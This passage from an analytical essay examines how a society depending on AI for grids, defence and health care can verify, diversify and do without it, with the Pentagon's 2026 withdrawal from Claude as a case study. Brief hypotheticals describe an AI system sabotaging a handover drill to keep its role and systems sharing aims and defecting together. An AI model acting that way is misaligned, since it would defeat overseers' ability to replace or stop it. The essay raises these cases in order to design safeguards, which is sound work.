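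On the grid, such a budget would run out fastest when people most needed the system. A storm that required sixty switching operations could use up the budget in an hour, and pausing the system then might cause a blackout. Someone would also have to score the actions well, because an action that is reversible for the equipment can do permanent harm to people. The authority can restore a hospital's power, but patients may die while it is off.

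### Asking a person first

The authority can require a dispatcher to approve an action instead of forbidding it. This lets the system propose anything, including a remedy that nobody foresaw. But approval takes time, and sometimes there is very little. Before the Iberian blackout, Spanish operators were manually connecting shunt reactors, devices that bring the voltage down. ENTSO-E found that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and that manual switching took too long to connect the rest. Faster switching might not have prevented the blackout, which had several interacting causes. But an approval that takes five minutes would be useless in a collapse that takes 24 seconds.

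Suppose one in 10,000 of the grid system's commands would do 1,000 units of harm, and a dispatcher would catch half of these. Requiring the dispatcher's approval would then prevent an average of 0.05 units of harm per command. If the five-minute wait for approval normally does 0.01 units of harm, the requirement is worthwhile. If the same wait does 5 units of harm in an emergency, the requirement is worthwhile only when more than one command in 100 would be harmful. The authority could therefore be right to drop the requirement in an emergency, even though that may be when a bad command would do the most damage.

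Approval also takes up people's attention. If the system issued 10,000 commands a day and a dispatcher needed two minutes to consider each, the work would take 333 hours a day, or 42 people on eight-hour shifts. Five people on the same shifts would have about 14 seconds for each command, and could easily start approving out of habit. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further mistakes, and that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss a danger that the AI misses. A dispatcher who sees only what the system displays has little basis for disagreeing with it.

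The authority can recover some speed by approving a rule in advance. For example, it might allow the system to disconnect up to 5% of customers for up to 30 minutes whenever supply falls far enough below demand. This resembles the advance authority given to junior officers. Because no person reviews each use of the rule, the system may still apply it when the shortage isn't large enough. In a country of forty million, that mistake could cut off two million people, though the rule would limit the outage to half an hour.

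Feaver's preferred remedy is more time to decide. He told the senators that systems which give a president that time, such as missile defences, are among the wisest investments, even when they are expensive. The grid authority could install batteries that keep the supply steady for ten minutes after a major fault, so that dispatchers could consider drastic commands without letting the grid collapse. The batteries would need simple controls of their own, because otherwise the dispatchers' extra time would depend on the system they were checking.

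### Accepting only outputs that people can check

If people can check an output independently, they don't need to trust whatever produced it. Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a formal language, such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. An invalid step fails the check even if nobody understands how the AI found the proof, or if the AI has aims that nobody would approve of. People must still trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. They also give up any true result that the AI cannot prove in this form. A rejected proof rarely hurts anyone, because people rarely need a theorem urgently.

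A grid schedule can also be checked, though less fully. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends that trusted software produce the numbers and that a separate step compare them with physical and operating limits before they reach an operator. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) lists some of those limits, including voltages, generator output and the heat equipment can bear. It also describes a design that tests a change in isolation and can undo it. The authority has hours to run these checks on tomorrow's schedule.

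But a proof contains everything its checker needs, while the safety of a schedule depends on the state of the grid. If the system and the checker rely on the same faulty readings, the checker will approve a dangerous plan. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured this on a simulated local grid, using 1,654 requests to let solar installations export more power. With falsified shared data, a check based on those data approved 95% of the unsafe requests. A check that also used separate meter readings approved about 3%, or 20% when the falsification was tailored to that check.

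The better check also rejected 22% of the safe requests. Those it rejected were all within 1% of the voltage limit. Xia had deliberately placed the requests close to the limit, so needless refusals would probably be rarer in ordinary operation, though a grid under strain may spend more time near its limits. Xia also let AI agents decide whether to consult independent readings. They often did, but they still approved some unsafe requests. A compulsory check outside the agents blocked nearly all of those.

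Even a perfect check can only reject bad outputs. If the system sent no schedule, or only unsafe ones, the authority could still have no usable schedule by morning. Checking is therefore better at ensuring that the system never does something harmful than at ensuring that it always does what is needed. It also covers only the requirements that people have written down. A schedule that respects every voltage limit might still give one province all the power cuts, unless someone had added a rule about sharing them.

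Whether a check can protect a vital service depends on what people can establish before they have to act.

| Output | What people can check in time | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Every step | Whether the theorem says what people meant |
| Tomorrow's grid schedule | Whether it respects the physical limits, if the data are right | Whether the forecast is right |
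| Switching during a grid collapse | Simple fixed limits, checked automatically | Whether another action would work better |
| Medical treatment | Maximum doses and known drug interactions | Whether the diagnosis is right |
| Identifying a military attack | Whether separate sensors agree | What the other side intends |

The medical and military judgements are hard to check because the decisive evidence often arrives after the decision. A pharmacist can confirm that a dose is within the safe range, but the diagnosis may still be wrong. The outcome doesn't show whether the decision was good, because some patients recover despite a bad decision and others die despite a good one. A commander may have only minutes to decide, and the enemy may be trying to falsify the evidence. People in both professions often deal with this uncertainty by asking for a second opinion.

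### Dividing the work among several systems

The authority could get its second opinion from another AI system. Suppose that two systems each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, they fail together 1% of 1% of the time, or 0.01%. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, such as an error in their training data. The shared cause makes both fail 0.1% of the time, and their separate failures coincide a little more often than that alone:

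$$0.1\% + (0.9\%)^2 \approx 0.11\%$$

The pair now fails together about eleven times as often as two independent systems would. That is still only a ninth as often as a single system fails, but adding a third system with the same weakness would lower the rate of joint failure only to about 0.10%. Even if just 1% of the failures shared a cause, the pair would fail together about twice as often as independent systems would.

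How the authority combines the systems matters too. Suppose each one fails to act in 1% of emergencies and acts in 1% of cases when it should do nothing. If the errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Fails to act when needed | Acts when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two may act alone | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two must agree to act | 2% | 0.01% |
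| Two of three must agree to act | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two systems, the authority must choose between "always" and "never". With three, majority voting seems to provide both. But if a tenth of the errors have a cause common to all three systems, both error rates for majority voting rise to about 0.12%.

When stopping is safe, engineers can require two systems to agree before operation continues. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes Swedish railway controls that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their results differed for too long, because the crew could land without it. A power grid with no dispatchers has no equally safe way to stop.

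The authority could also give each system a different part of the job. If one system forecast demand, another wrote the schedule and a third operated the switches, none of them could run the grid alone. But if the service needed all three and each failed independently 1% of the time, the service would fail about 3% of the time. Alternatively, each system could run one province. Local failures would still happen, but a nationwide failure would be much less likely unless the systems shared a weakness.

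### Do different AI systems fail independently?

Knight and Leveson tested whether separate programmers make separate mistakes. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing their work. Six programs never failed in a million tests, and the rest succeeded more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would imply if the failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

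About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. The first faults that Knight and Leveson examined were in programs from both universities. One possible explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small application and did not mean that using multiple versions of a program was useless.

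In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed an initial test failed together in 429 cases out of a million, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake and drew the wrong circle around three points.

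Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But more than half of the failures by single programs came from one very bad program, which two better ones could usually outvote. Voting therefore protected well against one unusually poor program but much less against a mistake that several programs shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across twelve models and a wider set of 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%. That was less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% of it when all the programs came from the same model.

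Different language models also often make the same errors. On one leaderboard examined in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to choose the better of two answers. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. To express what this does to the evidence, the paper uses a standard formula for n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that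 they always err together:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The correlation among the three models was 0.56, so they provided as much statistical information as 1.4 independent judges. The paper also tested five smaller models, each prompted in two ways to make ten judges. Their correlation was only 0.21, but the ten amounted to only about 3.5 independent judges.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among fifteen models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one. The models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so they could look like a confident majority.

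None of these experiments measured failures in a power grid or a hospital, so the authority cannot use them to get the shared fraction it needs for its calculation. But they suggest that AI systems are unlikely to fail independently, and that buying them from different companies does little to fix this. Greater variety can help, since Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with smaller ones. But a vote among the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a larger mixed group, because the mixed group included weaker judges. For the grid, a simple program with its own instruments might be a better partner than another language model. It could not write a schedule, but it could catch some dangerous ones, and it would not have learned from the same data.

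All of these measurements also concern mistakes, but systems with similar training might share unwanted aims too, and so fail together on purpose. Testing them on questions with known right answers provides almost no evidence about how likely that is, so the authority could not justify using even the 0.11% figure for deliberate defection.

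## How can a society keep the ability to do without it?

A society may have to manage without an AI system it depends on because the operator withdraws it, a fault takes it down, or people stop trusting it. The best-documented case of a large organisation giving up an AI system it relied on is the US Defense Department's removal of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026. The removal took more than seven months, during a war, and most of the work moved to other AI systems.

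### How the Pentagon gave up Claude

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to win approval for the Pentagon's classified networks. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Many analysts used it through Maven, Palantir's platform for organising intelligence such as satellite images and drone footage. Claude summarised reports and helped to identify possible targets, but it was not connected to weapons.

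The department's leaders became alarmed about their dependence after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic described the question as routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wondered what would happen if the model refused a request or went down during the next operation. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Michael told the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and that the leaders realised they relied on one supplier and had no alternative.

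Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on terms. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 27 February, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth promised "a seamless transition", according to Fortune (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

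On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision legally unsound but offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took. A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove the models from their systems, including systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the department would consider exemptions only for critical activities with no viable alternative.

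On 17 March, Michael said that the leading models were proving largely interchangeable and that "the disruption is, we think, minimal" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*). The same day, the department's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

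People closer to the work were less confident. In a Reuters report carried by Military Times, the head of a government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel to search large datasets. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven because many of Maven's prompts and workflows were created with Anthropic's coding tool. Other staff were replacing Claude as slowly as they could, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay, hoping for a settlement.

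The deadline also slipped from 2 to 29 September, because a second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the 180 days. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude, which was difficult because software companies build on one another's products.

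On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". But the BBC's sources, who included former defence officials and contractors, said that Claude was part of Maven and had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran (reprinted in MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). The two versions are hard to reconcile, unless Maven's main work had moved while some analysts could still use Claude. In November, Michael made a narrower claim than the department had in October. Asked in an interview whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war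 activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

A judge in California ruled for Anthropic in the dispute in August, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court gave weight to Anthropic's influence over the model, which the company trained and could in theory update. The government's doubt was therefore mainly about Anthropic as the operator. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

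### What the withdrawal shows

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model is simple. Security approval, rebuilding workflows and retraining staff were slow. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people who had learned to look for Claude's mistakes would overlook the different mistakes of its replacement. If she is right, some of the harm from leaving a supplier comes after the old model is gone.

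The transition took seven months, longer than the "seamless" six that Hegseth promised but much shorter than the 12 to 18 in the most pessimistic forecast. The department may have hurried certification, or the longer estimate may have applied only to the hardest cases. It is unclear whether the disruption was minimal, because no published figures show how many tasks were late or wrong. Michael says that Maven's users prefer the new models. Another official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, but attributed this partly to features the government systems lacked, such as the ability to build agents.

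The department had months of notice, competing suppliers, and an old supplier that was willing to help, advantages that a more dependent customer might lack. If Anthropic had gone bankrupt on the first day of the war and its service had stopped, the same department would have suffered much more harm. Anyone estimating D should therefore state how much warning people would get.

None of this shows that the United States depended on Claude for its survival. The military analysed intelligence before it had Claude, and staff could still do some of the work with spreadsheets. The continued use of Claude in wartime shows that people found it valuable, but people also keep using valuable tools they could do without.

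The Pentagon also stopped depending on one supplier but continued to depend on AI. If it had lost confidence in all large language models, switching to OpenAI's or Google's would not have helped. Michael has said that the leading models may converge and become more interchangeable. That would make it easier to switch between them, but would probably also make them more likely to fail together.

### A loss without notice

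In October 2025, many companies lost a service they relied on, with no warning. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage, and many other services depend on DynamoDB, one of its databases. The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and lasted 14 and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack and Snapchat among the services affected.

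Amazon blamed a hidden race condition, a fault that appears only when automatic processes act in an unlucky order (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). The fault was in the system that manages the database's internet addresses, so other programs could no longer find the database.

The database errors lasted less than three hours, but connection errors in another service began at 5:30 a.m. and continued until 2:09 p.m. A backup that could last only three hours would have run out long before everything worked again. The fault also affected the launch of new virtual servers, so a customer who planned to start spare servers in the same region during an emergency might have been unable to start them.

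Most of these customers could wait a day, but the grid authority could not, because an unbalanced grid can collapse in seconds. It would need a fallback that was already running or could start automatically, and that did not rely on the computers, networks or data that had just failed.

### What the alternatives cost

Different losses call for different preparations.

| Preparation | Sudden outage | Supplier withdraws | Flaw shared by AI systems |
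|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who can run the service by hand | Helps if they are on shift | Helps | Helps |
| Simple spare equipment | Helps if it starts automatically | Helps | Helps |
| Portable data and workflows | Too slow | Helps | Little help |
| A second AI supplier | Helps unless both fail together | Helps | Little help |

The 200 standby dispatchers imagined earlier would cost €16 million a year, or 40 cents for each of the country's forty million people. Suppose that losing the AI system for a month would cost the country €5 billion without them and €3 billion with them. They would then be worth paying for if the chance of losing the system for a month were above 0.8% a year. They would also let the authority act on warnings that it would otherwise have to ignore, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

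Dispatchers can take over from the AI only if the grid's equipment allows them to balance it by hand. The authority could require every home battery and car charger to follow a fixed timetable whenever the AI's signal stops, which would make demand more predictable. The timetable would waste some fuel, and it would have to stagger the devices, since millions of chargers switching on at once could cause a blackout. If there were five million devices and the feature cost €10 each at the factory, the total would be €50 million. Adding it later, at €100 for each electrician's visit, would cost €500 million. The authority would also have to turn down improvements that worked only under AI control, and over the years losing them might cost more than the equipment.

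Only a drill can show whether these preparations work. The authority could switch the system off in one province for a day and let the dispatchers take over. Suppose this wastes €2 million of fuel and carries a one in 1,000 chance of a local blackout costing €500 million. The expected cost is €2.5 million per drill, or €10 million a year for four drills. The authority would learn how much harm a stop does, which it needs for the stopping rule and would otherwise have to guess. But a few days a year would not keep everyone's skills fresh. In the simulation described earlier, people stayed resilient only when they did 40% of their tasks without AI.

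Organisations are likely to make drills too easy by holding them in mild weather with the best staff on duty. If the system acted to keep its role, it could also make a drill go badly, for example by leaving the batteries nearly empty just before the handover. The authority could guard against this by not telling the system when a drill will happen, and by checking the state of the grid beforehand with its own instruments.

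Portable data and workflows make it easier to change suppliers. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a design for this in response to the Pentagon dispute. It defines *decision sovereignty* as a state's control over which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets each task, when versions change, what the system may refuse, what records it keeps, and who approves the final action. A state can lack this control even if a person approves every decision, because a supplier may determine which options that person sees.

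In Wei and Shu's design, commercial models do the analysis and deliver it in a common format to software that the state owns. That software holds the rules, records and approval steps, so the state can replace a model without rebuilding them. If no suitable model is available, the service continues in a reduced form planned in advance. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification, a test on which the Pentagon would have done badly in January 2026.

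The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu keep their internal methods secret, so it is hard to judge how well it would work. A common format may also leave out whatever one model does better than the rest, and it cannot transfer what users have learned about how a particular model behaves. Every mission would also come to depend on the state's own software.

Switching away from a product can be hard even when its supplier can't withdraw it. Companies can download many Chinese AI models and run them on their own machines. Yet a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that removing such models from American companies later would take years. Companies would presumably spend much of that time finding the models and rebuilding what they had attached to them, as at the Pentagon. Keeping an up-to-date list of where each model is in use would take little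 effort and save some of that time.

A second supplier requires another contract, another certification and enough real work to keep it ready. It also has to keep working when the first one fails. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. The times in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) imply that all three were having problems for about half an hour from 7:43 Pacific time. During that half hour, a customer with contracts for all three might have had no working system.

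SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported a failure at its data centre in Memphis, and Engadget notes that Anthropic rents computing power from the same company. But nobody has confirmed that the outages had a common cause, and OpenAI blamed a routing error for part of its own. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions speculation that people rushed to ChatGPT after losing Claude and Grok. Even if they didn't, a backup shared by thousands of customers may not have room for all of them at once.

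AI companies depend on suppliers of their own. OpenAI (2026) traced an outage on 23 July to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. After the first recovery, the provider's automatic protection against attacks disrupted traffic again. Before counting on a second AI company, the grid authority would need to know whose data centres and networks that company uses, and whether it has reserved capacity for the authority.

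### What the law requires

Some laws require organisations to be able to leave a supplier, and others require them to be able to stop a system. In terms of the stopping rule, an exit plan reduces the harm caused by stopping, and a stop button makes an attempt to stop more likely to succeed.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Firms that buy computing services for critical functions must identify alternatives, and must have, test and review plans for leaving a supplier without disrupting their business. Their contracts must also include a transition period in which the supplier keeps serving them, which is roughly what Anthropic voluntarily offered the Pentagon. But the law does not require a bank to be able to work without AI, and a plan to switch to another AI company could probably satisfy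 it.

The EU AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, defence or national security.

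The Act includes little about how a service should continue after someone presses the button. A regulator could perhaps read the rule as requiring a fallback, because a grid whose dispatchers have retired may have no safe state in which to halt. But the Act mentions backup plans only as one possible way to make a system robust. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, requires providers of essential services such as electricity and health care to plan for business continuity, though it was not written with AI in mind.

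In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in the U.S. Congress, could require anything that relied on an AI to switch to a backup, but that would help only if a backup already existed.

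### An off switch for AI development

A government might want to keep existing AI systems running but prevent anyone from building more dangerous ones. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that could take this option away and uses his own judgement to rate how hard each would be to reverse. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, six as difficult, and four as reversible, including AI companies' political influence. One of the six difficult ones is society's dependence on AI, together with public support for it.

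He argues that dependence makes restraint politically harder. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the immediate drawbacks of restraint become more obvious, even if the danger of continuing is greater. Investors will also have put large sums into data centres, expecting AI to keep improving.

Barnett's plan would limit these burdens by letting people keep using existing systems. Governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, gather most AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict some research, and inspect one another's compliance. The grid country could keep its system and would not need to bring back its retired dispatchers.

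That would change if a catastrophically dangerous model already existed. Governments would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training, and such a model might run on only a few processors. No one yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. If countries did not trust the monitoring of chips either, Barnett thinks they might, as a last resort, power the chips down and let foreign inspectors confirm it. A country whose grid and hospitals ran on those chips would suffer the full harm of shutting them down, so it might be unable to join the agreement unless it had kept a fallback.

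Barnett sees no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a model is trained, nobody knows what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends that governments act early by tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring companies to report what their systems can do, and starting talks between the United States and China.

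His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance proposes that, if a halt is not yet politically possible, countries should start by building an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let humanity stop dangerous AI projects and verify that they had stopped. Building these could take years, so starting after a disaster might be too late. MIRI expects the idea to appeal even to people who do not want a halt now, since they may still want to be able to order one.

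The argument for having the option is easier to accept than MIRI's argument for using it, which relies on the belief that the present course will probably end in human extinction. But having the option is also risky, because whoever controlled the switch would have great power over everyone who used AI. MIRI thinks the risk of authoritarian rule would be relatively low if countries built the switch together, though that seems hard for rivals to do.

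An off switch could also make accidental losses worse. Chips are easier to monitor if they come from a few factories and are kept in a few large data centres. But in a country that depends on AI, this concentration means a single fire, attack or mistaken order could stop much more at once. This makes fallbacks that work without any AI chips more valuable, whether or not anyone uses the switch on purpose.

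### Can a country afford this if its rivals do not bother?

The Estonian journalist Hans Väre, in *Where is our AI kill switch?*, argues that a state that keeps generators and drinking water for power cuts should also have a way to cut dangerous AI out of critical infrastructure. He also says that neither the United States nor China dares to slow AI development, for fear that the other will pull ahead. The same fear could stop a country from preparing to do without AI. Spare capacity costs money every year, may never be needed, and could leave a country that pays for it behind one that doesn't.

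How serious this is depends on what a society gives up to keep the capacity. Standby dispatchers at 40 cents a person don't make the AI system slower or less capable, so a rival that saves the money gains almost nothing. Keeping a system simple enough for people to take over is a bigger sacrifice, because it can make the system worse at its job every day.

An air-defence network might intercept 90% of missiles if its designers leave everything to the AI, and 80% if they keep it simple enough for human crews to operate, so twice as many missiles would get through the simpler network. But if an enemy disabled the AI, the crews could still intercept 50%, while the other network would intercept none. The simpler design intercepts more missiles on average if the chance of losing the AI is above one in six. An enemy would have an obvious reason to try to disable the AI of a country with no crews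 to take over, so that country may be less secure than its test results suggest.

The objection holds when the chance is below one in six, and a country that looked only at its average performance would then drop the crews. A regulator might make all the supermarket chains keep a fallback. Rival states have no regulator, but they could agree to the same rule and inspect each other's drills.

A country also has reason to care whether its rival keeps a fallback. If both sides discovered a dangerous flaw in their AI systems, a rival that could not survive without its system would probably keep using it, despite any promise to stop. Helping the rival build a fallback could therefore be worth some expense.

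## What makes such dependence right or wrong?

A fallback protects people if their AI system fails or acts against them. But suppose the imaginary grid system does neither. It runs for a century, shares power fairly among the provinces and never cuts anyone off without good reason, although it could have at any time. Some philosophers think the people living under it would still have lost something important.

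### Living under a kindly master

Their argument comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party. Its leading modern proponent is the philosopher Philip Pettit. His *Domination and Subordination* (2026) starts from the Roman view of a slave as someone who depends on a master's will. Even a slave whose kind master let him do whatever he liked would still need the master's permission. Pettit calls the power to interfere at will in another person's choices *domination*, and he thinks it makes people unfree even if nobody ever uses it. In his terms, a worker has latitude but not liberty if an employer could fire them for speaking about politics but chooses not to at election time.

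Domination matters most when it affects the choices people need to live well, such as where to live and whom to associate with. Pettit says people are secure enough in these choices if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Villagers whose power the grid system could cut off might fail this test. If they wanted to campaign against AI, they would have reason to wonder how the system would respond, even if it would do nothing.

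Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, finds the same effect in much less important systems. A man secretly shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser, because otherwise adverts for rings might appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. He has changed his behaviour because of what an algorithm might do, before it has done anything to him.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the argument to superintelligence. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that people might survive only as long as computers allowed it and, if they were lucky, as pets. Sparrow replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". An AI that interfered only for people's good would be a benevolent dictator. Sparrow holds that people under a power are free only if they can check it, and that the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow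 it.

By that standard, a country can lose its freedom even if it can still switch the system off. If doing so would kill thousands of people, a working off switch may be no check on the system's power. Keeping dispatchers would then protect the country's freedom as well as its electricity supply.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, doubts that domination is always bad. Luck says that if Sparrow's argument worked, nobody should want a perfectly good God to exist, because such a God would dominate everyone. Luck also imagines that new technology corrupts humans and they set out to destroy every other civilisation in the galaxy. An AI that could act against human interests might prevent this, but one that never could would let it happen. Parents dominate their children too, and removing all their power to do so would probably leave the children worse off. Luck concludes that people should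 accept domination by an agent that would interfere only when it was right to.

Luck is surely right that freedom from domination can't outweigh everything, since few people would choose to die rather than depend on a benevolent machine. Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence makes the opposite mistake, because it counts years of life and leaves freedom out. But Luck's argument depends on the agent being of the right kind, and a country that only partly trusts its system does not know whether it is. Luck is not confident that even a friendly AI would qualify. The country also becomes less able to manage alone over time, unlike children, who outgrow their dependence.

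### Can a machine without a will dominate anyone?

Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that an automated system does not dominate people, just as a storm that blacks out a city does not dominate its citizens. Domination requires an agent with intentions, and a program that applies rules has none. They also argue that automation can make people freer. A police officer who decides whom to search has power over everyone on the street, and people may feel they must be polite to him. Nobody would need to flatter a machine that applied a published rule, because it would have no moods.

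Pettit's account supports part of this. He holds that a dominator must know about its power, so a grid system that did not know it could black out a province would not dominate anyone, however dangerous it was. But Sparks and Jayaram assume that the system has no will, which is doubtful for a system that plans ahead, understands what it controls and pursues its own goals.

Even a system with no will has an operator. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of a bank whose algorithm decides who gets a loan. If customers cannot challenge its decisions or influence the people behind it, the bankers impose their will through the algorithm. Sparks and Jayaram think automation reduces domination only under certain conditions, including that citizens can contest the decisions and that the system relies on reasons everyone could accept. The company that operates the grid can change the system whenever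 it likes, so without such conditions it dominates the people who depend on the system. Nationalising the company would not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Romans distinguished domination by private parties from domination by the state, and a government that nobody could hold to account would take over the company's power.

Better explanations would not be enough either. *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2024) compares the developers and deployers of AI in health care, finance and the courts to a dictator who explains when and why he will interfere with his subjects. His subjects understand him better, but they still can't make him serve their interests. Maas therefore wants laws that give citizens power over how companies develop and use these systems, since companies can ignore people they only consult.

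Although Sparks and Jayaram favour automation, they identify another loss. People can criticise a machine but cannot sensibly blame or resent it. They make an exception for a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they thought remote from their concerns. An official may feel ashamed when a family asks why their street lost power, and may decide differently next time. A machine's designer is several steps away and can say, sometimes truthfully, that nobody could have foreseen the machine's particular decision.

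### Is this different from needing electricity or insulin?

People already depend for survival on power grids and medicines they could not make themselves. If dependence were enough for domination, almost nobody in a modern society would be free, and adding an AI system would make little difference.

Pettit avoids this conclusion by distinguishing self-sufficiency from independence of another's will. A diabetic will die without insulin, but that need alone does not put her in anyone's power. If the law requires pharmacists to supply her at a fixed price, and she can go to another pharmacy or to court when one refuses, she is not dominated. If her only supplier may refuse her on a whim, she is dominated, even if it has always delivered.

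So depending on an AI system does not necessarily wrong anyone. A country could depend heavily on a system and remain free if the operator had a legal duty to serve everyone and courts could enforce that duty. The comparison with insulin fails if the system has aims of its own and the country depends on it too much to stop it. Courts can fine a company, but they would have no obvious way to make such a system obey.

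### Agreement when the alternative is death

Perhaps the people could settle whether this dependence is right by agreeing to the system. Suppose the grid country holds a referendum in year fifteen, and 80% vote to keep the system because the alternative is weeks without power.

Their vote should count for something. A patient who agrees to surgery because she will otherwise die has given valid consent, and it would be perverse to deny her the operation because she had no real choice. Thomas Hobbes went further in *Leviathan* (1651), arguing that without a state, even a promise made to an enemy out of fear of death is binding.

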